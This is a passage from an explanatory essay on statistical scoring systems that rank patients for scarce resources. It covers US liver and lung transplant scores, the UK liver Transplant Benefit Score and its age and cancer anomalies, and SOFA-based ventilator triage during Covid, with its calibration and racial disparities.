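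The points for women mainly correct the prediction. Muscle produces creatinine, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman could be as ill as a man and still get a lower score. It is less certain whether the correction worked. HCPLive's *Liver Transplant Access in the MELD 3.0 Era* (2026) discusses a study of more than 60,000 adult candidates between 2020 and 2024. Soon after the change, women received more top-five offers and more transplants relative to men, but their odds later returned to about where they had been. The liver specialists Kimberly Brown and Nancy Reau suggest that body size may matter more than sex, because surgeons often decline a liver that is too big for a small patient. Dora could therefore move up the match run and still not get a transplant because the livers she is offered do not fit.

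### Six goals in one lung score

Until March 2023, the network sorted lung candidates into classes, partly by whether they were inside or outside a circle drawn around the donor hospital. Now each candidate gets a composite allocation score out of 100 for each pair of lungs, and the score falls gradually with distance from the hospital. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the score's original weights and the revised ones that took effect in 2026.

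| Goal | What earns points | Weight in 2023 | Weight in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Short expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival afterwards | Long expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Help for patients who are hard to match | Blood type, antibodies and height, in equal parts | 15 | 14.2 |
| Priority for the young | Being under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
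| Reward for earlier donation | Having donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.7 |
| Efficiency | Short distance from the donor | 10 | 15 |

Several of these goals correspond to principles that Persad and colleagues discussed. Prioritizing urgency is a version of treating the sickest first, which they rejected, and considering survival after transplant is a version of counting life-years. Giving points to earlier donors is a form of reciprocity. Persad and colleagues did not set weights for their principles, so the lung committee had to choose them. It decided, for example, that having donated a kidney should count a fifth as much as the greatest possible urgency.

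Small differences in score matter more than the 100-point scale suggests. An adult who has never donated an organ cannot get the 25 points reserved for children and past donors, and few people score high in every other category. Valapour, Masotti and colleagues report in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that more than half of the adults who received lungs in 2024 had scores between 29 and 36.

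Statistical models supply the two survival estimates. One model estimates how many of the next 365 days a patient would live without a transplant, and the other how many of the 1,826 days after one. The score converts each estimate into points and adds them, whereas a measure of survival benefit would subtract one estimate from the other. A patient can therefore rank high by being very ill, by being likely to do well afterwards, or by a mixture of the two. Statisticians also help people choose the weights. Before the network adopted the score, the lung specialist Maryam Valapour and colleagues simulated six versions of it on patients on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019, and compared how many would have received transplants or died waiting.

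### What happened after 2023

The first results were good. Lung transplants rose from 281 per 100 patient-years of waiting in the year before the change to 327 in the year after it, according to OPTN (2024). (One patient-year is one person waiting for a year. The rate can exceed 100 because most people wait only a few months.) Deaths and removals of patients who had become too sick fell from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* shows that survival six months after a transplant stayed the same. The emphasis on urgency therefore does not seem to have sent many lungs to patients too ill to benefit.

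Comparing two years does not prove that the score caused all of the improvement. Lung transplant rates had been rising for a decade, and hospitals were also using more lungs from older donors and from donors whose hearts had stopped. Some of the gain may also have been temporary. Valapour and colleagues, who count only adults, report 13.4 deaths per 100 patient-years in 2023 but 16.2 in 2024. They suggest that the new system quickly found lungs for the sickest people on the list, so those still waiting were healthier for a while. If they are right, 2023 was an unusually good year and 2024 is closer to what we can expect from the score.

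The score also had faults that only showed up in use. People with blood type O can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, while people with type AB can receive them from donors of any blood type. Transplant rates for type O patients fell soon after the launch, and in September 2023 the network gave them more points. In 2024 the transplant rate was still 271 per 100 patient-years for type O, compared with 908 for type AB, although death rates on the waiting list were much closer.

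The lung score gives candidates shorter than 150 centimetres many extra points because few donor lungs fit them, and they now receive transplants at a higher rate than candidates between 150 and 160 centimetres. The slightly taller group had the highest death rate of any height group in 2024. Valapour and colleagues think this group may be nearly as hard to match but gets far fewer extra points for height.

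Some differences in access to transplants arise outside the formula. UNOS points out that income and insurance play no part in the ranking, and none of the score's goals concerns race. Yet Black candidates had a transplant rate of 250 per 100 patient-years in 2024, compared with 366 for white candidates. These figures alone do not show what causes the gap. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review of the lung system, finds that patients are also at a disadvantage if their hospital is cautious about accepting organs, so two people with the same score can have different chances of a transplant.

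### The change of 2026

Under the new system, more than half of lung transplants involve a distance of 500 miles or more, compared with fewer than 15 per cent under the earlier one. In October 2025 HRSA linked the 2023 score to a rise in lungs offered out of order, and the Board asked the lung committee to consider giving more weight to distance.

An invented example shows the effect of such a change. Farida is very ill and has 30 of the 90 points available for everything except distance, while George has 25. Farida is far from the donor and gets a fifth of the distance points, while George gets three fifths.

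| | Distance worth 10 points | Distance worth 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Farida | 30 + 2 = **32** | 28.3 + 3 = **31.3** |
| George | 25 + 6 = **31** | 23.6 + 9 = **32.6** |

With the higher weight George gets the first offer, though nothing about either patient has changed.

The committee looked at simulations of several options on 17 November 2025. Twelve members voted to leave the score alone and monitor the results, partly because out-of-order offers had already become less common. The vice chair then asked them to choose a fallback in case the Board insisted on acting. Nine chose a weight of 15 per cent, with a new scale for distance, and three abstained. In the simulations, this option shortened the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles, and deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. Three days later the Board voted 30 to 2 to raise the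 weight to 15 per cent as an emergency measure (OPTN, 2025).

The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), supported by 17 other patient groups, sent a letter asking why the Board had overridden its own experts. It warned that more of the patients who are hardest to match would die. The simulations are weaker evidence for that warning than the letter implies, but they don't show that the change is safe either. HRSA's representative expected useful data within about two months, but a representative of the national transplant registry warned the committee that deaths on the lung list are too rare for a short trial to reveal a modest increase. They also noted that patients who wait longer may reach surgery in worse condition, which a count of deaths on the list would miss.

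The new weights are in force, as OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms. They will expire twelve months after taking effect unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces them. Patients and at least one large transplant programme opposed them in public comments in July 2026. No final decision appears in OPTN's announcements up to early November.

### When the score does not fit the patient

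A formula based on blood tests will be wrong about some people. Liver cancer, for example, can threaten a patient's life while the blood tests still look fairly good. A hospital that thinks a patient's MELD score is too low can apply to the National Liver Review Board, whose members come from a nationwide pool of liver transplant doctors. The members follow written guidance, according to OPTN's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses and Update to Alcohol-Associated* diagnoses. They can approve an exception score, which the computer then uses to rank the patient.

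Lungs also have a review board, which gained its role in children's cases because of a public dispute. In 2013 the parents of Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old with cystic fibrosis, protested that a rule for children under 12 put her behind adults in line for adult lungs. *Girl Prompts Small Change to Organ Transplant Policy* (Lupkin, 2013) reports that the network kept the rule but let doctors ask the board to consider individual children as adults. The 2023 score went further by giving points to every candidate under 18.

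Exceptions can also show that the formula itself is wrong. Before the 2023 reform, almost two thirds of liver candidates under 12 had an exception score, because the children's version of MELD underestimated their risk of dying by as much as 17 per cent. When most of a group needs exceptions, it makes more sense to fix the formula, and the network did so. Exceptions also don't always help enough. OPTN (2025) reports that lung candidates with diseases of the blood vessels in the lungs were more likely than others to die or become too sick for surgery, even after the board approved an exception.

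Like Schelling's donors, the reviewers respond to one identified patient. They do not see the files of the people who will move down the list. Written guidance limits the harm by making the reviewers treat similar requests alike.

### What the computer decides

In the terms set out earlier, a machine ranks patients for organs by carrying out a written rule, and some of the facts the rule uses are statistical predictions. Anyone with a calculator can check Dora's 22 points. Committees of doctors, patients and donor families propose what should count and by how much, and the Board approves it. These people decide whether a child should come before an adult, and the software applies their decision. Kidney ranking works the same way, though its rules rely more on waiting time and have had their own reforms.

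People have delegated more to the match run than UNOS suggests when it says it "does not decide who gets an organ". That statement is fair about who wrote the rules, but no doctor compares the first patient on the list with the second before the offer goes out. Offers follow the list's order unless a surgeon declines or the procurement staff depart from it, and being first or fifth can determine whether a dying patient gets an organ.

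The computer ranks only patients whom a hospital has listed. Anyone else has no score and appears on no match run. Seattle's physicians likewise removed candidates before the committee saw them. Doctors still make some of the most important refusals in the American system case by case, before any program ranks patients.

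## What happened when a score decided who was offered a liver in the UK?

The American liver score ranks most adults by how soon they are likely to die. Since 20 March 2018 the UK has ranked them by survival benefit, which is how long a patient can expect to live with the liver minus how long they can expect to live without it. The Transplant Benefit Score estimates this difference from 28 facts about the donor and the patient. It has favoured patients over 60, although a rule that rewards extra years of life might be expected to favour the young.

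### From the hospital's choice to a national ranking

Before 2018, a donated liver went first to the transplant centre responsible for the area where the donor died. According to Allen, Taylor and colleagues, who built the survival models behind the new score, the centre then chose one of its own patients based on estimated need. Doctors could estimate need with UKELD, the British counterpart of MELD. This formula uses a few blood tests to estimate how severe a patient's liver disease is.

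In November 2013 a working group began to compare other ways to allocate livers for NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ allocation in the UK. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. If survival were counted only from the day of the operation, a scheme that gave livers to the healthiest patients could look successful even if the others died waiting.

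The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three ways to allocate livers. A need-based rule treats the sickest first. A utility-based rule gives the liver to whoever will live longest with it, so the sickest are more likely to die waiting. A benefit-based rule ranks patients by how much longer they would live with a transplant than without one. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that in a simulation the benefit rule reduced deaths on the list and produced the most years of life. The working group recommended this rule in November 2014.

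When a liver becomes available, the computer calculates a new score for every eligible patient, because the score depends on both the patient and the donor. It uses 21 facts about the patient, such as age and type of disease, and seven about the donor, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The hospital has 45 minutes to answer and can accept the liver only for the patient named in the offer.

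The score applies only to livers from donors whose brain has died, and only to adults with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, a common liver cancer. Patients with sudden liver failure and some children are offered livers first, under other rules. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the liver goes to the nearest centre, and the doctors there still choose the patient. These livers are about twice as likely to fail. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors between March 2018 and September 2025. In about 2,400 of these, surgeons transplanted a liver that the scheme had offered to a named patient with chronic liver disease or liver cancer.

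A third group of adults has what British doctors call variant syndromes. One patient in this group had itching so severe that sleep and work became impossible. Such illnesses can ruin a life without making death likely within a few years, so a survival score would rank these patients low. The scheme instead assigns one liver in ten, chosen at random, to this group and ranks the patients within it by waiting time. Of 4,910 livers that reached this stage, 491 went to the variant group. The one-in-ten share is a value judgement, because survival data can't establish how much unbearable itching should count against a risk of death.

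### A limit of five years

Two statistical models supply the score. One predicts survival on the waiting list and the other predicts survival after a transplant with this particular liver. Both count only the next five years, or 1,826 days:

Transplant Benefit Score = expected days alive in the next five years with the transplant − expected days alive in the next five years without it

The second model assigns 1,826 days to a patient who would certainly live another 40 years with a new liver, and the same number to one who would certainly live five years and die the next day.

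To compare the effect on different age groups, researchers applied the models to data from 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002, combined with representative artificial data. The older and younger patients were equally ill by the usual measures, with a median UKELD of 56 in both groups.

| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
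|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

(The medians in the last row differ slightly from the differences between the rows above, as medians usually do.)

The older patients score almost twice as high. Nearly all of their advantage comes from the first row, because their predicted survival without a transplant is much shorter. The age groups look the same in the second row because most people of either age survive most of the five years after a transplant, and the models do not count what happens later. Counting the decades that a younger patient might gain would offset the difference in the first row.

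The limit also makes the second model nearly useless for ranking. Among the younger patients, the middle half of the predictions spans 716 days without a transplant but only 89 days with one. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so with the limit, the average for most groups is around four and a half years. They conclude that the score mostly measures need, although predicting survival after the operation was supposed to be the main improvement on the old system.

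Some patients over 60 could score high enough for a likely offer with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients would need a UKELD above 60, which means extremely severe disease, for the same chance. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures suggest that his claim was slightly overstated.

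A patient group had warned of the problem through official channels in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It wrote that the limit "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients, and argued that long waits particularly harm people who have not yet had the chance to build a career or family. The designers said they chose five years because data for that period were readily available and longer follow-up data were not. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why the designers kept the limit despite the warning.

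Narayanan and colleagues distinguish what designers want to know from what their data let them predict. The designers of the liver score wanted to know how much longer a person would live, but their target variable was the number of days alive within five years. Public information about the scheme concentrates on the 28 inputs, and a reader could study all of them without learning why a 30-year-old ranks below a 65-year-old. Removing age from the inputs would leave the five-year limit in place. It could also make the predictions less accurate, and other facts about a patient can partly stand in for age.

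### What a longer horizon would change

Two invented patients, Hana, who is 30, and Ivor, who is 65, show how much the five-year limit matters. Their five-year figures are the Edinburgh medians converted to years, and their lifetime figures are made up.

| Expected years alive | Hana, 30 | Ivor, 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with a transplant | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Next five years, without | 2.4 | 0.7 |
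| Gain within five years | **1.9** | **3.7** |
| Whole life, with a transplant | 25 | 12 |
| Whole life, without | 4 | 1 |
| Gain over a whole life | **21** | **11** |

Ivor gets the liver under the five-year limit and Hana gets it without the limit, though their illnesses are the same in both calculations.

Real patients may differ less from each other than Hana and Ivor do. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* (Alim, Lawendy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,898 American transplant recipients with the same number of similar patients who had no transplant, and counted how many years patients lived over a 16-year period instead of five.

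| Age | With a transplant | Without | Gain in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 12.57 | 7.64 | 4.93 |
| 30 to 49 | 12.24 | 5.81 | 6.43 |
| 50 to 69 | 11.11 | 4.81 | 6.30 |
| 70 and over | 6.49 | 2.82 | 3.67 |

People in their thirties and forties gained about as much as people in their fifties and sixties. These figures don't support the British score's large advantage for older patients, but they also don't show that the youngest always gain most. A 16-year limit still leaves out much of what a 25-year-old might gain. Alim and colleagues also excluded recipients who survived less than a year after the operation, which makes transplants look safer than they are and could hide differences between age groups. Only about a tenth of the patients without a transplant had five or more years of follow-up, so the figures for long survival without one depend on relatively few people. The British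 score's designers had a similar shortage of long-term data, and they would have had to guess more if they had used a longer horizon.

There is also a moral case for a short limit. If everyone who survives the operation counts for about five years, the score comes close to counting lives equally, whatever the patient's age. Without a limit, the score would rank Ivor behind almost any equally ill 30-year-old, and critics would call that age discrimination. The weakness of this defence is that the designers did not give it. They chose the period for which they had data, and the ranking of young and old followed from that.

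The score also compares a transplant today with no transplant, whereas Hana's alternative is to wait for another liver. She can expect to live longer than Ivor without a transplant, so treating Ivor first might save both of them. Persad and colleagues accept this reasoning for temporary shortages. But new patients of Ivor's age keep joining the list, so Hana may not reach the top until she is much sicker. The liver surgeon Nigel Heaton told BBC News that younger patients deteriorate while they wait, which makes a transplant less likely to succeed, and that some die without one.

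### When cancer seemed to lengthen life

The waiting-list predictions had a separate fault. If two patients were identical except that one had liver cancer, the score predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant, and so gave that patient lower priority. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), a letter to The Lancet, drew attention to the problem. In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

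The cause seems to have been separate models for patients with and without cancer. Each model could describe its own group fairly well, but people on the list with cancer may have been younger or healthier in other respects. Comparing the two models' predictions would then make cancer look protective. To see this, someone had to enter the same patient twice, once with cancer and once without, and compare the results. Narayanan and colleagues note that nobody could see it by reading the weights in either model. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* describes an alternative score that uses a single model for both groups.

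A reader who commented on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues thought they had made too much of the anomaly, and pointed to a reply in The Lancet. In that reply, Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This may be a good reason to give some of them lower priority, but it does not explain why adding cancer to a patient's record, with everything else unchanged, should lengthen the patient's predicted survival without a transplant.

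NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models on 4 October 2022 to correct how they handled cancer patients, but kept the five-year limit. In May 2023 it removed the effect of being in hospital from the predictions for patients without cancer. In April 2025 seven patient organisations still did not know whether the 2022 correction had worked, and they asked for an update in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025).

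### A patient with no way to appeal

Sarah Meredith joined the liver transplant waiting list in July 2021 with a rare complication of cystic fibrosis. Two years later, at 31, she had still not been called for a transplant. She told BBC News that she was in pain every day and had moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital.

Narayanan and colleagues retell Meredith's story from a Financial Times investigation published in November 2023. She learned by accident that a score would decide whether she was offered a liver. Her liver doctors did not know even the basics of how it worked. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. She also found that doctors could not override the score and that she could not appeal against it.

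She eventually found a web calculator built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team. Harrison was one of the researchers behind the letter about cancer. By changing the entries, she could see how her age affected her score. A patient needs to know what her score would be if one fact about her were different, and a calculator can show her that in seconds, even if she doesn't understand the survival model.

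The rules about offers, as much as the statistics, left her doctors without power. Under the old system, a doctor who thought that the blood tests understated a patient's illness could choose that patient for the centre's next liver. The new system doesn't allow this. Neither does the American one, but doctors there can ask for an exception score. The British policy mentions arrangements for exceptional cases, but patients had no regular process for challenging their priority.

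Doctors have some discretion over who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, so centres can use them to help patients who wait a long time under the score. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from September 2025, calls these livers a lifeline for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease usually diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. However, patients helped this way have to accept a liver with a higher risk of failure.

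### Fewer early deaths and longer waits

The best argument for the scheme is that fewer people die soon after joining the waiting list. NHS Blood and Transplant tracks non-emergency adult patients from the day they join. The table combines its yearly counts into two groups, patients who joined in the two or three years before the scheme could affect them and those who joined after March 2018.

| Time since joining | Died or became too ill, before | Died or became too ill, after | Had a transplant, before | Had a transplant, after |
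|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.6% | 3.6% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| 1 year | 10.9% | 8.6% | 67.4% | 64.0% |
| 2 years | 12.9% | 11.1% | 73.9% | 71.9% |

Deaths and removals within three months fell by more than a third. The share of patients who had a transplant in that time did not change, so the improvement probably came from giving livers to different people. One would expect this from a score that mostly measures who will die soon. The difference shrinks with time and is less than two percentage points after two years.

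The results also vary from year to year. Among patients who joined the waiting list in the scheme's first year, 6 per cent died or became too ill for a transplant within 12 months. The figure rose to 12 per cent for those who joined in 2020/21, during the pandemic, and was 8 per cent for 2023/24. The share who had a transplant within a year fell from 74 to 61 per cent over the same period. The scheme may still be better than the old one would have been in those years, but a comparison with 2014 to 2017 can't establish that.

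The score was introduced together with a national list, so the improvement can't be credited to the score alone. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that some of it came from letting livers travel to very ill patients in areas that had previously received too few. A national list ranked by UKELD might have achieved much of the same improvement. Patients who received livers under the new scheme were about as likely to survive the first year as earlier recipients, with no statistically significant difference. This is reassuring about the operations, but it is little evidence of whether the score added the years of life it was supposed to.

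Older patients gained the most. The scheme redirected livers from younger to older people, and death rates on the waiting list became similar across ages. According to BBC News, patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait about 40 days longer than those over 60, and by 2023 they waited 156 days longer. Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, replied that helping one group would inevitably disadvantage another.

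Olive McGowan, chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, defended the scheme by saying that it must prevent deaths on the list and give livers to those most in need. This aim is reasonable but narrower than the original one. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* promised fewer deaths and more years of life from donated livers. The monitoring gives some support to the claim of fewer deaths, but it does not test whether the scheme gains more years of life from donated livers.

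Defenders also point out that the older system used a formula. The reader who criticised Narayanan and colleagues said that they seemed to object to the new one only because it had more variables, and that calling an ordinary survival regression AI was misleading. The score combines predictions with a written rule, as the American lung score does. Centres used the old formula to help them choose, whereas the new score fixes the order of offers across the country, so a mistake in it matters more, even an ordinary software mistake. In September 2019 an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which altered how many patients appeared in the match run for eight days.

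Narayanan and colleagues do not want to abolish the score. They think predictions can be justified when doctors must choose quickly among hundreds of people (781 were on the list in NHS Blood and Transplant's 2024/25 annual report), and they accept that the scheme has saved more lives than the old one. Their deeper objection is that the score made a utilitarian principle, the most life for the greatest number, look like a technical choice. A committee can adopt a survival model and avoid the fierce argument it would face if it had to decide how many points to deduct for heavy drinking. The objection would be stronger if the score had maximised years of life, but the five-year limit led it to serve a different principle. The public had approved neither principle.

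### Plans for a new score

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme, and in April 2025 the seven patient organisations sent it their joint statement. They accepted that fewer people were dying on the list, but asked it to reconsider how the score treated age, publish the calculation clearly and count quality of life. One patient who waited more than three years wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." The organisations admitted that quality of life is hard to measure fairly across different diseases.

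By September 2025 the review committee had a draft that would change the basis of the scheme. PSC Support's response describes its main recommendations:

- a score based on need, which would include quality of life and medical facts beyond UKELD;
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable;
- standard exception points for some diagnoses, in place of the separate group for variant syndromes;
- an appeals process, to start immediately;
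- a calculator that patients and doctors could use.

The current score already mostly measures need, so moving from benefit to need would not be a reversal. A new score that ranked patients only by their risk of dying soon might still put older patients first, because age itself raises that risk. Much therefore depends on what "unadjusted" means. A committee could remove age altogether, reduce its weight, or correct the ranking until each age group received an agreed share of livers. Narayanan and colleagues suggest a version of the third method, which would at least make people state openly what share they consider fair. Adding quality of life would help patients like the one with unbearable itching, but the review found few reliable ways to measure it.

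In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete. Ian Rowe, who had co-written the letter about the cancer anomaly, and Lisa Mumford, the head of transplant statistics, would lead the changes. A month earlier, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* reported that statisticians were examining what effect the recommendations would have. No decision to replace the score seems to have become public in 2026. PSC Support has reason to worry about delay, because the review found that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

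The same body acted faster on hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 it announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week. Children had previously ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and doctors and families had protested that children waited five times as long. Critics knew what to ask for because the rule explicitly put children last, whereas young adults waiting for livers first had to find out why their scores were low.

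## Can a program tell who will benefit most?

The British liver score compares a patient's predicted survival with and without a transplant. A program that allocated ventilators in an epidemic would need to predict each patient's survival with and without a ventilator, and how long the patient would need it. When Covid-19 reached American hospitals in 2020, most plans for choosing among patients relied instead on a score that measures how badly a patient's organs are failing.

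### From organ failure to priority points

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: the lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, blood clotting and brain, with 24 the worst possible total. A European working group developed it in 1994 for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024), in *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, quote the designers' warning that SOFA is "designed not to predict outcome but to describe a sequence of complications".

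State plans used SOFA scores to predict outcomes anyway. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found public guidance in only 26 states, and that guidance varied widely. The table shows how four states turned SOFA scores into priority groups, with group 1 first in line. The cut-offs come from *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) and a simulation study, *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*.

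| Priority group | New York | Pennsylvania | Maryland | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–7 | 0–5 | 0–8 | 0–5 |
| 2 | 8–11 | 6–8 | 9–11 | 6–9 |
| 3 | 12 or more | 9–11 | 12–14 | 10–12 |
| 4 | none | 12 or more | 15 or more | 13 or more |

If hospitals had ventilators only for the highest-priority group, a patient with a score of 7 would get one in New York and Maryland but not in Pennsylvania or Colorado. Some plans also considered other illnesses. Maryland added three points for a patient whom another condition would probably kill within a year, so someone with healthy organs and advanced cancer could go from one point to four and drop in priority. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two guidelines to the same past patients. One put 4.3 per cent of them in the lowest-priority group and the other put 8.9 per cent there, and the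 two groups contained substantially different people.

### How well did SOFA predict death?

Statisticians test such a score for discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients correctly, and it is measured by the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the score gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Calibration means that predicted risks match what happens, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent die. A model that halved everybody's true risk would still put patients in the right order of risk, but it would be badly calibrated. If it instead gave everybody the average risk, it would be calibrated for the group as a whole but useless for choosing between patients.

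Raschke, Rangan and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)*, studied 2,440 Covid patients put on ventilators in 18 intensive care units in the American Southwest. SOFA, calculated from measurements taken in the two days before ventilation, predicted a median risk of death of 18 per cent, but about 65 per cent of the patients died. The researchers also built their own formula, C-TIME, from eleven facts that included age, blood oxygen and days on steroids. It predicted a median risk of 71 per cent.

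An error in predicted risk that is the same for everyone does not change who comes first, though it matters if a hospital refuses patients above a fixed level of risk. An error that is larger for some groups than for others can change the order. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, found that errors differed widely by age among 7,660 patients on life support, nine in ten of them with Covid. They fitted formulas to records from 12 midwestern hospitals and tested them at ten others. SOFA predicted that 13 per cent of patients under 40 would die, and 5 per cent did. It predicted 14 per cent for those over 80, and 31 per cent died.

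| Patients | AUC of SOFA | AUC of an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Covid patients about to go on a ventilator (Raschke and colleagues) | 0.59 | 0.75 (C-TIME) |
| Mostly Covid patients on life support (Hermsen and colleagues) | 0.54 | 0.62 (SOFA plus age) |
| All Covid patients at five hospitals (Sherak and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.80 (age alone) |
| Intensive-care patients before Covid (Sherak and colleagues) | 0.74 | 0.63 (age alone) |

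Dividing the scores into groups made the ranking worse. With New York's three groups, the AUC in the test hospitals was 0.51. More than three quarters of the cases in those hospitals fell into the top group, and New York breaks ties by lottery, so its plan would have been close to a random draw.

Age predicted death better than SOFA among Covid patients, but SOFA did better in general intensive care. A score that works for familiar diseases can therefore fail in an epidemic of a new one, which is when hospitals are most likely to need it. Developing a formula for the new disease takes time. C-TIME used records from June 2020 to March 2021, after the first wave.

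Many states removed age from their plans after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. Hermsen and colleagues want to put it back, because each extra decade of age raised the risk of death by the same amount as 2.6 extra SOFA points. They would use age because it helps predict who will survive this illness, not because young survivors have more years ahead, though an 80-year-old would lose priority under either rationale.

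### Errors that differ by race

Miller and colleagues compared SOFA scores with deaths among 95,549 Black and white patients in intensive care at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. In Pennsylvania's top priority group, 2.7 per cent of Black patients died, compared with 3.8 per cent of white patients. Black patients in effect needed a better chance of survival to get the same priority. Raising the cut-offs for Black patients by two points made the odds of death roughly equal. Judged by the adjusted cut-offs, Pennsylvania's plan would have wrongly denied top priority in 15.6 per cent of Black patients' hospital stays, New York's cut-offs in 9.0 per cent and Maryland's in 6.5 per cent.

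Part of the error seems to come from creatinine, the waste product that MELD also uses. Black patients have higher levels on average than white patients whose kidneys work equally well. They also have more chronic kidney disease, which SOFA gives similar points to sudden kidney failure. *Equitably allocating resources during crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) examined 113,158 patients with sepsis or sudden respiratory failure. SOFA again predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among white patients, and leaving out creatinine reduced the error.

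A hospital that checked only the AUC, which measures how well a score ranks patients by risk, could miss errors in the predicted risks themselves. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found no consistent pattern across ethnic groups in how well three scores ranked patients within each group. But all three predicted too many deaths, and the match between predicted and actual death rates was notably poor for Black and Hispanic patients.

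The evidence from Covid patients is more mixed. At Yale's hospitals, Sherak and colleagues found similar death rates among Black and white patients with SOFA scores of 3 or more. But *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, using records from the same hospitals, found that Black patients were more likely to score 6 or higher. If those scores were accurate, a well-calibrated rule would still have given Black patients lower priority, because they were more likely to be very ill. Better predictions would not settle whether a rule should compensate for that. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Critical Care in Public Health Emergency* (2021) is an attempt to do so, combining two considerations of efficiency with three of equity.

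### Risk of death is not benefit

Even a perfect prediction of death would not identify the patient whom a ventilator helps most. Pittsburgh's earlier template, the *Model hospital policy for allocation of ventilators* (2020), ranked patients from 1 to 8, and a low number was supposed to mean a "higher likelihood to benefit from critical care". But the number reflected the patient's chances of leaving hospital alive and of living longer afterwards, not the chance of surviving without intensive care. The 2021 version more accurately describes a low number as higher priority.

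Two invented patients, Jana and Karl, show the difference.

| | Chance of survival without a ventilator | Chance with a ventilator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jana | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Karl on Monday | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Karl on Wednesday, still without a ventilator | 1% | 5% | 4 points |

If the ventilator goes to whoever is most likely to survive on it, Jana gets it on both days. On Monday that wastes most of its benefit, because she will probably recover with oxygen and nursing. If it goes to the sickest patient, Karl gets it on both days, but by Wednesday it can hardly help him. If it goes to whoever would gain most from it, Karl gets it on Monday and Jana on Wednesday.

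The pandemic plans can be partly defended because they scored only patients who already met the usual medical criteria for intensive care. If all of those patients would die without a ventilator, each patient's gain from one equals their chance of surviving with it, so it makes sense to rank by that chance. The assumption that they would die is fair for patients who can no longer breathe unaided. It is weaker for an intensive-care bed, which some of the plans also covered, because some patients who would normally get one can survive on an ordinary ward.

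In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ferzana (2026) simulated 500 emergency patients competing for 50 scans and 30 monitored beds. Giving these to the patients with the most to gain produced 18 to 25 per cent more benefit than giving them to patients above a risk threshold, although both rules used equally accurate predictions. Ferzana judged both rules by benefit, which the first rule was designed to maximise. With simulated patients and this measure, the study illustrates the difference between targeting risk and targeting benefit, but does not show how much it would matter in a real hospital.

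### What the records cannot show directly

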